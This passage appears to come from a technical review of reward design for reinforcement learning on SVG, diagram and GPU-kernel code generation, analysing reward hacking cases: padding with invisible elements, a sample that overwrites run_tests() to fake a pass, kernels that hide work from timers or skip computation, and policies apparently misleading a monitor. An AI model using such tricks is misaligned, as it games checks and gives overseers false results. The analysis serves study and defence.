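The incentive returns as the weight grows, so the schedule works only if cutting code lowers the image reward more by then, which is plausible for a better model. If the faithful drawing now has an image reward of 0.95 and half as much code yields only 0.65, the two tie at a weight of 1.2 instead of 0.6. The schedule may also work because the learning rate in RLRF falls every 100 steps, so a large length weight late in the run acts through small updates. Rodriguez and colleagues give neither the final weight nor the pace of the increase, and they publish no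 length curves for either repair. Anyone copying the schedule could use pairs of their own rollouts to calculate the weight at which the two tie, and keep the length weight well below it.

The final models don't appear to have collapsed into writing very short files. In the main results table, the 7B model's files were longer than the references on average, and the 3B model's were only 199 tokens shorter. Every reference in that test set has at least 500 tokens, so a model that wrote half-length files would fall short by at least 250 tokens on average. However, a few very long files in which the model repeated itself could raise the average enough to hide many short ones.

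It is unclear how much the length reward itself shortened the code, because the comparison of reward mixtures lists image measures but no code lengths. The length figures for emoji, fonts and icons don't help either, because the 3B and 7B fine-tuned models have the same value as each other in each collection, which looks like a copying error.

### Redundant elements and a gentler penalty

*RefineSVG* describes the opposite problem. During reinforcement learning, its model tended to stack redundant elements that lengthened the code without improving the picture. SVG makes this easy because later elements can cover earlier ones. The model can't delete what it has written, but if it draws a hill badly, it can cover the hill with a patch of sky and draw another. The picture is as good as if the first attempt had succeeded, and GRPO then reinforces every token of the rollout, including those for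 the bad hill and the patch.

The remedy is a term that depends on the ratio $r$ of the generated length to the reference length:

$$R_{\text{eff}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1 + \cos\big(\pi \cdot \mathrm{clamp}\big(\tfrac{r-1.5}{1.5},\,0,\,1\big)\big)\Big)$$

A file up to 1.5 times the reference length gets the full length reward of 1. The reward falls to 0.75 at twice the reference length, 0.25 at 2.5 times, and 0 at three times or more. The length reward has a weight of 0.2. In the example of the faithful and the cruder drawing, both would get the full length reward, so the faithful one would score higher at any weight. Unlike RLRF's formula, this one gives no extra reward for files shorter than the reference.

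In training runs with the 3B model, *RefineSVG* compares the full reward with a version that lacks this term. Without it, responses grew past 6,000 tokens early on and settled at around 1,500. With it, they settled at about 800. Measured on the output after 100 training steps, however, the difference was small:

| Length term | DINO similarity | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine, as above | 0.8542 | 364 |
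| Linear | 0.8521 | 351 |
| Step at 1.5 times the reference | 0.8510 | 339 |
| Step at 2 times the reference | 0.8528 | 346 |
| None | 0.8498 | 394 |

The two comparisons may differ because a training response contains a first draft as well as the corrected file, and because nine tenths of the training pictures are complex. Either way, the length term accounts for only a small part of the reduction in code length. The fine-tuned 3B model averaged about 8,900 tokens on the test set. If the table refers to the same pictures, a run without any length term had already cut this average to 394. The intermediate training on corrected drafts and the penalty for code that fails to render probably both helped. The penalty applies to endless files because they have no closing tag.

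The final models average 319 tokens (3B) and 634 tokens (7B), and *RefineSVG* takes these low counts as a sign that training removed redundancy. The lengths of the test set's references cast doubt on this. Of the 1,000 pictures, 470 have references of 700 to 2,048 tokens and 350 have references of 2,048 to 12,288, so the average reference must have at least 1,046 tokens. The 3B model's average output is therefore less than a third as long as the average reference, and the 7B model's is at most about 61% as long.

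Some of that is surely redundancy in the GitHub files, but some is probably missing detail, because the 7B model writes twice as much as the 3B model and scores better on every image measure. The length term can't have caused this, as it gives no extra reward for going below 1.5 times the reference length. RLRF's collapse also continued past the point where the printed formula stops rewarding shorter code, so in both projects something other than the length term may favour short files.

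### Diagrams with too little in them

Simplification can also pay when the reward contains no length term at all. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GVR-Coder*, trained language models with 14 and 32 billion parameters to turn meeting notes and office documents into diagrams. A vision-language model, Gemini-3-Pro, looked at each rendered diagram for six kinds of defect: overlapping elements, faulty connections, overflowing text, clutter, misalignment and hidden content. The aesthetic reward was

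$$R_{\text{visual}} = \frac{\max(0,\; 6 - N_{\text{errors}})}{6}$$

where $N_{\text{errors}}$ is the number of defects found. None of the six defects is "the diagram leaves out half of the meeting". A diagram with two boxes has little that can overlap and a diagram with one box has no connections to get wrong, so the safest way to a high score is to draw less. When Xu and colleagues trained on this reward alone, the model drifted towards overly simple structures, which they call "over-simplification".

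They countered it with a second reward for the number of drawing elements, such as `path`, `circle` and `line`. With $n_{\text{gen}}$ elements in the generated code and $n_{\text{ref}}$ in the reference, the complexity reward is 1 if $n_{\text{gen}}$ is at least 80% of $n_{\text{ref}}$, and $n_{\text{gen}}/(0.8\,n_{\text{ref}})$ otherwise. The total is the plain sum of the two rewards. The table applies it to three invented rollouts for a reference with 50 elements:

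| Rollout | Elements | Defects | Aesthetic | Complexity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full diagram | 45 | 3 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Nearly empty diagram | 5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 1.13 |
| Nearly empty diagram with 35 invisible elements | 40 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

Under the aesthetic reward alone, the nearly empty diagram scores 1.00 and the full one scores 0.50. Adding the element count reverses that order, but it also lets the rollout in the last row score higher than both.

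Padding of this kind is cheap because the reward code counts tags without checking what they draw. On a canvas 800 units wide, none of these three elements shows up in the picture:

```
<circle cx="5" cy="5" r="0"/>
<path d="M0 0"/>
<rect x="900" y="0" width="10" height="10"/>
```

The circle has no radius, the path moves to a point without drawing a line, and the rectangle lies outside the canvas. A policy could also hide shapes under the background, draw the same box twice, or split one line into ten short ones without changing the image. The complexity reward has no upper limit on the number of elements, but adding a limit wouldn't help, since a padded file only needs to reach the 80% mark.

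Xu and colleagues don't report any padding. Responses stayed between 3,000 and 4,000 tokens throughout training, which they take as evidence against degenerate shortcuts. This is weak evidence against padding, because thirty-five empty circles take only a few hundred tokens and would go unnoticed in that range, especially if the model also left out real content.

The results suggest that the trained model's diagrams are at least more often free of obvious defects. Gemini-3-Pro accepted 57% of the 14B model's diagrams as faultless before reinforcement learning and 65% afterwards. Because Gemini-3-Pro also supplied the training reward, the figures from two other judges are more useful. Acceptance rose from 58% to 64% with GPT-5.2 and from 56% to 62% with Qwen3.5-397B. However, all three judges used the same scoring protocol, and a list of visual defects can't reveal missing content. The human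 ratings and the separate factual accuracy test cover the complete system, which also repairs each diagram up to three times after generation, so they can't isolate the effect of the two rewards. Xu and colleagues also don't give acceptance rates for a model trained on the aesthetic reward alone.

A stricter count would include an element only if deleting it changes the rendered image. The reward code would delete the elements one at a time and restore only those that made a difference, so two identical boxes on top of each other would count as one. This takes an extra rendering per element. GeoSVG-RL's browser-based checker processes 18 files per second, so a diagram with 40 elements would take more than two seconds. Testing a few random elements per file may be more practical. Requiring a minimum visible area would exclude stray dots.

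The split line would still pass this check, because removing any of its pieces leaves a gap. For diagrams, rewarding the content itself makes more sense. Xu and colleagues check whether a diagram omits key steps or participants named in the text, though only for evaluation. Using this check as a training reward would penalize these omissions directly, but it would require another call to a judge that the policy may learn to exploit.

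### Rewards for longer reasoning

Length rewards can also go wrong when the designer wants more text. Language models often solve mathematical problems better when they write a long chain of thought before answering, so several projects have rewarded length.

In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a reward that depends on correctness and length. Correct answers always earn more than wrong ones. Shorter correct answers earn more than longer ones, which saves computation, while wrong answers earn more when they are longer, which is meant to keep the model reasoning when a problem is hard. With enough training, the model began to lengthen its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself. The researchers counted the word "alternatively" as a sign that the model was trying a different approach, and the model came to use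 it less often.

This exploit appeared where the main reward didn't distinguish between attempts. When the model can't solve a question, every attempt is wrong, so only length changes the score. The same happens when a picture is too complex for an SVG policy. All its rollouts get similarly poor image rewards, so the shortest ones score highest under RLRF's formula.

Multiplying the image reward by the length reward would not prevent this in the earlier example, where the cruder drawing would still score higher (0.75 against 0.675). Granting the length reward only when the image reward is above 0.8 would exclude that drawing. But the policy could then learn to produce half-length files that score just above the threshold, so the length reward's weight would still have to be small.

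Solutions can also grow too long when the reward ignores length. When Yeo and colleagues gave 1 point for a correct answer regardless of length, their models wrote longer and longer solutions until many solutions hit the limit of about 16,000 tokens, and accuracy fell. Solutions cut off at the limit had no answer and earned nothing, which eventually held back the growth. Giving longer correct answers a larger reward made length increase sharply.

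*An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) also found that models exploit rewards favouring long responses. Its reward for complex reasoning steps counts the steps in a solution up to a preset maximum. Like the 80% mark in GVR-Coder, this limits how much a policy can gain from padding, but the policy can still raise its reward by padding up to the maximum.

*Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) reports a more encouraging case, in which a model was trained without correct answers, using only a reward for format and length. The researchers tracked the longest stretch of text that each response repeated. Repetition was high at first, fell sharply after about 15 steps and then stayed low. The early repetition came mostly from formatting errors, such as stacked answer boxes, and a model trained on correct answers showed the same drop, so the drop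 mainly reflects the model learning the format. The result does show that a length reward needn't lead to verbatim repetition, although this measure wouldn't detect a model that restated the same idea in new words.

Yeo and colleagues dealt with the repetition by penalising repeated sequences of words, and found that the penalty worked best when applied to the repeated tokens instead of the whole response. It wouldn't transfer well to SVG, where legitimate code is often repetitive. Forty windows in an office block are forty `rect` elements that differ only in two coordinates. A model stuck in a loop can produce similar code, with one number increasing from line to line. A safer rule for SVG would penalise only opaque elements that exactly duplicate an earlier one, including its coordinates, and leave loops with changing numbers to a length penalty that starts well above the reference length.

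## Rewarding ordinary programs for passing tests and running fast

The reward for a program that sorts a list or multiplies two matrices has to come from running it, because the program produces no picture to score. The scoring code can check whether the program compiles, whether it returns the right outputs for a set of test inputs, and how long it takes.

Each check is only a proxy for a good program. Compiling shows only that the text follows the rules of the language. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) rewarded compiling while training a model to write programs for graphics processors, and the model produced programs that compiled but weren't necessarily correct. A bonus for rendering can favour blank pages in the same way. Tests cover only the inputs that someone chose. If every test input is positive, a function that should return the absolute value passes by returning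 its input unchanged. A measured time depends on when the timer starts and stops, on the size of the input, and on the program used for comparison.

### A test function that the model can replace

In an open-source experiment from December 2025, a policy learned to tamper with its tests. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on 992 medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a collection of programming exercises. They ran GRPO for 200 steps of 256 rollouts each, with 16 rollouts per problem. A rollout earned 3.0 points if its code passed the tests and 0.5 if the code was in the right format.

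The prompt mentioned that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate the solution. If the solution defined a function with the same name, the new definition replaced the real one. This invented answer to a problem about medians would earn all 3.5 points:

```
class Solution:
    def findMedian(self, numbers):
        return 0

def run_tests():
    print("all tests passed")
```

The prompt didn't tell the model it could do this, and before training only 0.09% of its responses hacked the tests or tried to. In every run without a countermeasure, hacked rollouts outnumbered correct ones after about 80 to 100 steps. On new problems, 79% of the trained model's responses failed the real tests but passed their own. Another 14% solved the problem but still replaced the test function. The evaluation varied the function's name, so the model hadn't just memorized one fixed string. A control model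 trained without the loophole hacked about 0% of the time.

The needless replacements probably spread because GRPO reinforces every token of a successful rollout, including those of a replacement test function that contributed nothing to the success. Once that function is in place, a correct solution gets no more reward than a wrong one. Late in some runs, the models shifted from correct answers with a replaced test function to plain hacks.

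A designer who knows about this loophole can close it by running the tests in a separate process that the solution can't modify. The researchers left it open on purpose to represent loopholes that nobody has noticed yet.

### Penalties, screening and inoculation

The researchers compared two ways of using a monitor that flags hacked rollouts. A penalty subtracts 3.0 points from a flagged rollout's reward, and screening removes the rollout from the update. They tested each method with three monitors. The first had access to the results of the real tests. The second was a linear probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The third was Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, prompted as a judge. Each combination of method and monitor had three training runs.

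| Monitor | Result with penalty | Result with screening |
|---|---|---|
| Real test results | About 0% hacking | 0.9% hacking |
| Linear probe | 0% hacking | Hacking took over in one run of three |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No run above 20% hacking | Hacking took over in two runs of three |

With the real test results, both methods also produced better coding performance than the control without a loophole. The researchers couldn't explain this, but they suggest that the control model may have wasted effort on similar tricks that didn't work.

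Penalties suppressed hacking better than screening because of how GRPO computes advantages. A screened rollout has no effect on the model, so the model isn't discouraged from replacing the test function, and correct solutions that include a replacement still get reinforced. A penalised rollout stays in its group with 0.5 points, which is below the group's average whenever another rollout succeeds, so its tokens become less probable.

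The same mechanism makes false alarms more harmful with a penalty than with screening. If the monitor flags an honest solution, screening discards it, but a penalty discourages the model from writing good code. At equal monitor accuracy, coding performance was 2.3 percentage points higher with screening. Less accurate monitors reduced coding performance under both methods. The correlation between monitor accuracy and coding performance was 0.83 for screening and 0.75 for penalties.

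A monitor's accuracy is a poor predictor of how well it suppresses hacking. The Haiku judge classified only about half of the rollouts correctly during training, but it caught roughly 85 to 95% of the hacks, so most of its errors were false alarms. The researchers also deliberately degraded the monitor with real test results by flipping 10% of its labels. With a penalty, hacking under this 90% accurate monitor averaged 15%, because one of the three runs failed.

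The failed run shows how to set a penalty. A hack earned 3.5 points if the monitor missed it and 0.5 if the monitor caught it. At a catch rate of 90%, it earned 0.8 on average, more than the 0.5 for an honest failure. With a catch rate of $q$ and a penalty of $P$, a hack earns $3.5 - qP$ on average. To bring this below 0.5, the penalty must exceed $3/q$, or about 3.33 at a 90% catch rate. The researchers suggest 4.0, which would lower the average to −0.1 but would also take more points from honest solutions flagged by mistake. A run with a penalty below the threshold can fail but does not always do so. The judge missed hacks at a similar rate, and its penalty runs did not fail.

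Screening failed in a different way. In one run, the monitor discarded more than half of the rollouts, so the few hacks it missed made up a large share of the update.

Inoculation prompting, which needs no monitor, uses a system prompt during training that asks for the hack or permits it. The researchers remove this prompt after training. The method is meant to teach the model to hack when told to, instead of as a general habit. Results ranged from little hacking after some runs to almost complete hacking after others. The prompt that protected best told the model to pass the tests and explained the loophole, but it also reduced coding performance the most.

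Some policies also seem to have learned to exploit the monitor. In runs where hacking took over, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 points between the first and last ten steps. The Haiku judge was worse at assessing long responses, and in one run the responses grew to more than 1,000 tokens while the judge's accuracy dropped. In a run with the probe, the policy began adding comments that misdescribed its code, although this observation comes from another language model's comparison of the responses. These runs were too few to show that the policy was evading the monitor rather than drifting for some other reason.

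### Falling back on the reference code

Most work on rewarding speed concerns GPU kernels, small programs that run in parallel on a graphics processor. The usual benchmark, KernelBench, has 250 tasks. Each supplies a working program in PyTorch, a library for neural networks, and the model must write a faster equivalent. Baronio and colleagues trained on 180 of these tasks with the score

$$S = \mathbf{1}_{\text{correct}}\left(0.3 + \frac{T_{\text{baseline}}}{T_{\text{kernel}}}\right)$$

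where $\mathbf{1}_{\text{correct}}$ is 1 if the outputs match the reference on random inputs and 0 otherwise, and the $T$ terms are the running times of the PyTorch program and the new kernel.

A copy of the PyTorch program is correct and runs at the same speed, so it scores 1.3. A genuine kernel that is correct but half as fast scores 0.8. The formula therefore rewards copying more than a reasonable first attempt.

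In early runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, the policy copied the reference, inherited its methods, or wrapped a broken kernel in a `try` statement that fell back on PyTorch. Baronio and colleagues attribute this to the model's weakness. If a copy is the only one of 16 rollouts with a positive score, its advantage after division by the standard deviation is +3.87, regardless of how large that score is.

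They switched to a stronger model with 32 billion parameters and gave a score of zero to any code that contained forbidden PyTorch calls or the words `try`, `except` or `pass`. The stronger model then found a subtler shortcut on tasks that combine several operations. It wrote kernels for the steps that need little compute and left the most compute-heavy step, such as a convolution, in PyTorch. A stricter check now rejects any use of PyTorch's functional operators.

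Matching text like this is crude but takes little compute. It can also reject good code if the list is too broad. The paper describes a ban on anything containing `torch.nn`, but the trained model's showcase kernel uses `torch.nn.Module`, so the actual check must be narrower than described.

Another flaw was that KernelBench ran the reference program before the new kernel. The new kernel could then receive the same block of memory for its output, with the right answer still in it. A kernel that computed only part of the result would pass. Baronio and colleagues fixed this by running the new kernel first.

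### Work outside the timed interval

In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) rewarded speedup on the same benchmark and found a loophole in the timer. A graphics processor can run several queues of tasks, called streams, at once, but KernelBench recorded start and end times only on the main stream. If a kernel moves 10 milliseconds of work to a second stream, the main stream may be free after 0.5 milliseconds. The measured speedup is then 20-fold, even though the result takes as long as before.

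The policy used this trick in 82 of the 250 kernels it wrote, which raised the reported overall speedup to 18×. Li and colleagues found that instructions in the prompt weren't enough to stop it. They changed the timer to wait for every stream before recording the end time.

GitHub users noticed a related trick in which the kernel returned an object that looked like a result but did the calculation only when the correctness check read its values. The scoring code now requires an ordinary PyTorch tensor with memory already allocated before the timer stops. The policy also reduced batch sizes and other task settings, and stored old results to return when an input appeared at the same memory address. The stored results sometimes passed because the correctness check allowed small differences.

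*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) documents similar exploits by AI agents that optimise kernels, including hiding work from the timer and reusing outputs. Its defences against reuse include running several correctness trials with random inputs and clearing the processor's cache before each timed run.

Li and colleagues also added a second model that reviews the code whenever the reward jumps, with the three most similar known hacks in its prompt. A jump can also come from a legitimate optimization. On a task that multiplies a diagonal matrix by a full one, for example, their policy achieved a 64× speedup by scaling the rows instead of performing a full matrix multiplication.

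Finally, they standardise the rewards and clip them to between −1.5 and 1.5 to limit how much any single large reward can influence training. They justify the limit by saying that a 1.5× speedup is already substantial, but after standardisation the limit is in standard deviations, not multiples of speed.

A second standardisation may also undo the clipping. Suppose 15 kernels run at the reference speed and one exploits the timer. That kernel's standardised reward is 3.87, which clipping reduces to 1.5. But the paper describes another standardisation within the group, apparently after the clipping, which would restore the 3.87 because the other 15 rewards are still equal. Clipping the final advantage instead would preserve the limit.

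### Kernels that do no useful work

By 2026, several projects were writing kernels in Triton, a language similar to Python. A simple check for genuine kernels looks for the marker `@triton.jit` in the code. *Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested AutoTriton, a model trained with such a check, and found hacks in about 10% of its output on single-operation tasks. In these cases, the model wrote a kernel with the marker but never called it.

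The scoring code in *Dr. Kernel* records which kernels run. It also runs each program in PyTorch's training and evaluation modes, because one hacked program skipped the real computation in training mode. If no Triton kernel runs, the program counts as incorrect. Without this check, performance stopped improving after about 50 steps, while the full system kept improving for much longer. Liu and colleagues also cap the rewarded speedup at 3. Since their method doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the cap limits the lead of a fake 18× kernel over an ordinary one to 2 points instead of 17.

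The policy could still earn a reward by replacing a trivial step with a kernel. Liu and colleagues call this "lazy optimization" and give an example where the new kernel accounted for 0.014% of the processor's running time. To discourage this, they add the kernel's share of the total running time to the reward, so a correct program earns 1 plus the speedup plus this share. They argue that the speedup will dominate because the share can't exceed 1.

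This isn't always true. Suppose the original program takes 10 milliseconds, 9 of them for a convolution. A lazy rewrite of a tiny step leaves the time unchanged and scores about 2.0. A poor new kernel for the convolution takes 12 milliseconds, which raises the total to 13. The speedup is then 0.77 and the kernel's share of the running time is 0.92, for a reward of 2.69. The policy gets a higher reward for making the program slower, at least until it can write a fast convolution. This may be acceptable if it encourages the policy to attempt the hard part, but the bonus should then shrink later in training.

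Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, found further variants. Some kernels only copied their input, added zeros or multiplied by one. In other cases, the program discarded the kernel's output or never reached the branch containing the kernel. Their first defence traces the names used in the code from the entry point and requires at least one to be a kernel. This catches a kernel that the code never refers to, but one named in an unreachable branch would pass. For such cases they use GPT-5 as a judge, with a list of known hacks and a category for unfamiliar ones. Recording which kernels run, as in *Dr. Kernel*, would catch the unreachable branch without a judge, but not the kernel that adds zeros.

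Their reward also limits the gain from a false time. It is zero for an incorrect kernel and otherwise

$$R = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(1 + s - 1.8)}}$$

where $s$ is the speedup over PyTorch's own compiler. A kernel as fast as the compiler's scores 0.55, and no speedup, real or fake, can score more than 1. But a correct kernel that runs ten times slower still scores 0.33. Training raised the share of correct kernels from 43.7% to 77.0%, while the average speedup of the correct ones rose only from 0.73 to 0.81. Tehrani and colleagues attribute this partly to the reward's weak emphasis on speed and partly to the harder problems that the trained model now solves.

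### The choice of inputs and baseline

A kernel can finish within the timed interval and still be wrong. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for a kernel that computes ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The benchmark's random inputs all lay between 0 and 1, where ReLU changes nothing. The model's kernel returned inputs of the expected shape unchanged and scored a 374× speedup. This evaluation involved no training, but training a policy on the same score would strongly reward the trick.

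Zhang and colleagues repeat each correctness test with the inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. The negative inputs expose the ReLU shortcut. They also time the PyTorch programs with TF32 enabled, a setting that speeds up matrix multiplication on recent Nvidia processors but slightly reduces precision. If the PyTorch programs ran without it, a kernel could appear much faster just by using TF32.

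Under both changes, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. On tasks that combine several operations, the stronger baseline lowered the average from 1.67 to 0.88, and the extra tests lowered it further to 0.85. *Dr. Kernel* also found that results depended on the baseline. Its 14-billion-parameter model beat ordinary PyTorch by at least 20% in 25.6% of attempts on such tasks, but beat compiled PyTorch by that margin in only 1.9%.

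How an evaluator scores cheating can matter even more. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated the length of software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time, measured in hours of human work. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust.

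### Different reward curves

An exploit that half works earns no credit from a test, so the policy has to produce a complete one by chance before training can reinforce it. The LeetCode model initially hacked or attempted to hack in 0.09% of rollouts, which is about once every four or five steps with a batch of 256. Once the hack starts to spread, the pass rate can climb quickly to a level that the model couldn't plausibly reach by solving the problems. The untrained model solved about 20% of the training problems. If every response has the right format, a 20% pass rate gives an average reward of 1.1, and a 93% pass rate gives 3.3.

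Image similarity varies by degree, so an exploit such as RLRF's tiny viewBox can develop gradually, and the reward curve may rise as smoothly as it would if the drawings were improving.

Measured speed is also graded, but it has no natural maximum, so a single exploit can stand out as an 18× or 374× speedup. Capping the speedup at 3× limits the exploit's effect on the policy update, but it also makes a fake 374× kernel look the same in the reward curve as a genuine 3× one. The training log should therefore record the speedup before the cap.

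## Weighting the rewards and setting the optimiser

A cap on speedup keeps one measurement from dominating a kernel's reward. SVG rewards usually combine several measurements, and most projects balance them with a weighted sum. Rodriguez and colleagues compute

$$R_{\text{total}} = \sum_i w_i R_i$$

where each $R_i$ is one reward, such as pixel similarity or code length, and $w_i$ is its weight. An exploit that raises one term now has to make up for whatever it loses on the others. If it loses nothing on the others, the sum offers no protection.

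### What mixing rewards can prevent

CTRL-S is a model with a typical mixture. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Reasoning in SVG-LLMs via Multi-Task Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained it on text-to-SVG, image-to-SVG and the repair of flawed SVG drafts, with 14,400 examples for the reinforcement learning stage. The model writes a step-by-step plan, then code whose groups match the steps. It has four rewards:

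- Format: 1 if the response has exactly one plan followed by one SVG file that CairoSVG can render, and 0 otherwise.
- Picture: DINO similarity to a reference image, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
- Text: similarity between the rendered image and the instruction, measured with Long-CLIP because standard CLIP cuts text off after 77 tokens.
- Code efficiency: a term that penalises needlessly long files.

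The text-to-SVG examples also have reference images, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote their captions from existing drawings. With a reference image to compare against, a rollout loses more reward for writing the prompt into the picture. The table shows the picture and text rewards for three rollouts, with invented scores and equal weights.

| Rollout | Picture | Text | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good drawing | 0.92 | 0.28 | 1.20 |
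| Caption alone | 0.65 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| Good drawing with a small caption | 0.90 | 0.38 | 1.28 |

On the text reward alone, the bare caption scores highest. Adding the picture reward puts the good drawing ahead of it, but a good drawing with a small caption scores higher than both. The small caption raises the text reward by 0.10 and lowers the picture reward by only 0.02. The picture reward would need more than five times the weight of the text reward to discourage it, so stripping or banning text is simpler.

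Comments are even easier to cut. The CTRL-S references contain descriptive comments, but neither image reward depends on them. If the efficiency term rewards every token saved, the policy can delete the comments without lowering any other reward.

Adding image rewards doesn't help if they share the same flaw. In RLRF, the tiny viewBox shrank both images before the comparison, so it would have distorted the pixel, edge and DreamSim rewards together.

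A designer can also rule out some trade-offs. *SVGFaith* (2026), which studies how to measure whether an SVG matches its prompt, trains a model to write graphs of facts. The reward sorts these graphs into tiers by completeness. A graph in a higher tier always outranks one in a lower tier, and other qualities only affect the ranking within a tier. A nearly empty graph therefore can't outrank a more complete one by being tidy, as a nearly empty diagram could under GVR-Coder's aesthetic reward. The check that assigns the tiers still has to be hard to exploit, because a padded graph that passes it would outrank every unpadded but incomplete graph.

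### How much the full mixture adds in RLRF

Rodriguez and colleagues recommend combining all their rewards. Their evidence is an ablation with the fine-tuned 3B model, trained for 800 steps on each mixture and tested on SVG-Stack-Hard:

| Rewards | MSE | DINO | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 7.48 | 92.6 | 78.40 | 17.44 |
| Pixels | 4.77 | 95.85 | 88.25 | 10.90 |
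| Edges | 4.60 | 95.60 | 88.30 | 10.95 |
| Pixels and edges | 4.50 | 95.65 | 88.25 | 10.95 |
| DreamSim | 4.90 | 95.90 | 87.90 | 11.30 |
| DreamSim on edges | 4.85 | 96.00 | 87.90 | 11.35 |
| DreamSim on edges, edges, length | 4.75 | 96.00 | 88.30 | 10.80 |
| All | 4.55 | 96.00 | 88.45 | 10.75 |

The full mixture has the best SSIM and LPIPS and ties for the best DINO similarity, but the pixel and edge rewards alone give a lower MSE. The differences are small. Every mixture has an MSE between 4.50 and 4.90, and DreamSim alone, which Rodriguez and colleagues say performs poorly, achieves 88% of the full mixture's improvement in MSE. That share assumes a starting MSE of 7.48. If the true starting value is 9.48, as in the main results table, the share is 93%.

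Such small differences are hard to tell from chance because the table gives one value per mixture and no measure of variation between runs. The 3B model has an MSE of 4.79 in the main results table, 0.24 above the full mixture's value here. That gap is more than half the range between the mixtures, though the number of training steps may explain part of it. Nearly every value for the trained models is a multiple of 0.05, which suggests rounding, so the 0.05 difference between the two lowest pixel errors means little.

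The table also reports the best checkpoint from each run. If a model improved for 400 steps and then learned an exploit that ruined its drawings, the table would show the result from before the exploit. The table therefore can't show that mixing prevents reward hacking. Scores from the last checkpoint would be more informative.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that, in their training curves, pixel and edge rewards together converge faster than either alone, and faster still when DreamSim is added. This is a good reason to combine a pixel-based reward with an embedding reward such as DreamSim. The case for including every reward term is weaker, because no run removes just one term from the full mixture.

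*RefineSVG* kept the reward terms fixed and varied their weights, using its 3B model after 100 steps. The default weights of 0.3 for pixel error, 0.5 for DINO similarity and 0.2 for code efficiency give a DINO similarity of 0.854. Raising the DINO weight to 0.6 and reducing the pixel-error weight to compensate increases this to 0.857, while lowering the DINO weight to 0.3 and increasing the pixel-error weight reduces it to 0.841. Putting more weight on DINO naturally improves the DINO score, and the comparison lists no pixel errors, so it doesn't show which weights give the best overall balance.

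A term's influence also depends on how much its score varies between rollouts. *RefineSVG* computes its pixel reward as $\exp(-\kappa \cdot \text{MSE})$. At the trained model's typical error of about 0.077, raising $\kappa$ from 1.5 to 5 makes the reward roughly 2.5 times as sensitive to a small change in error, even though its weight stays at 0.3. The choice hardly mattered in the test, where the MSE was 0.078 with $\kappa = 1.5$ and 0.080 with $\kappa = 5$. It could matter more in other projects, so it is worth logging each weighted term's standard deviation within groups alongside its average.

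*Chart2SVG* (2026) gives the visual reward more weight than the code reward, while keeping the code reward large enough to discourage invalid and verbose files. These weights are a sensible starting point, but the optimiser can change the balance between the two rewards.

### When a small weight stops being small

RLRF starts its length reward at a weight of 0.1 to prevent files from collapsing. Whether this works depends on how the optimiser turns rewards into advantages. Suppose four rollouts have equal image scores and differ only in length, with a reference of 1,000 tokens. Under RLRF's length formula, they receive:

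| Tokens | Length reward times 0.1 | Minus group mean | Divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.075 | −0.0115 | −1.46 |
| 900 | 0.084 | −0.0025 | −0.32 |
| 800 | 0.091 | +0.0045 | +0.57 |
| 700 | 0.096 | +0.0095 | +1.20 |

With subtraction alone, the preference for the shortest file is tiny. Division turns it into an advantage as large as that of an excellent drawing in an ordinary group. The weight also cancels out, so a weight of 0.01 or 10 would give the same last column.

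The effect weakens when image scores differ between rollouts. If the scores vary independently of length with a standard deviation of 0.1, a rollout whose length reward is one standard deviation above average gains only about 0.08 in advantage after division. With a standard deviation of 0.01, it gains about 0.62. A low weight therefore limits the length reward's influence only while image scores still differ enough between rollouts.

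Image scores are nearly equal when every rollout copies an easy picture well, or when every rollout fails on a hard one. Shortening the code may be what the designer wants in the first case, but in the second the policy learns to write shorter code that still fails. RLRF's pixel reward makes such ties more likely because it gives −1 to any greyscale drawing whose correlation with the target is zero or negative. A yes-or-no judge produces ties even more often.

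The equations in RLRF only subtract the mean, so the small weight should work as intended under them. However, Rodriguez and colleagues built their training code on two open-source libraries, EasyR1 and VERL, whose settings may differ from the equations. Anyone reproducing the method should check whether the code also only subtracts the mean.

*RefineSVG* divides by the standard deviation, but its length reward avoids the problem in this example. All four files are shorter than 1.5 times the reference, so they get the same length reward, and the division has no difference in length reward to amplify. Using a flat reward across a range of acceptable lengths is more reliable than giving the length reward a small weight, because it works whether or not the advantage is divided by the standard deviation.

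*Back2Struct* (2026), another image-to-SVG project, subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. It cites the wide variation in reward scales between diagrams as a reason for using GRPO. Subtracting the mean removes differences in the average reward but not in the spread, so diagrams with widely varying scores still have more influence on the update. The best argument for dividing by each group's standard deviation is that it equalises this influence. A compromise would be to divide by a single standard deviation computed over the whole batch, which leaves the relative weights of the reward terms unchanged in every group.

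### Nearly decided groups

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu and colleagues call the effect of division a difficulty bias and remove it in their corrected algorithm, Dr. GRPO. They analysed answers that are either right or wrong, so their analysis also applies to an SVG reward based on a yes-or-no judge.

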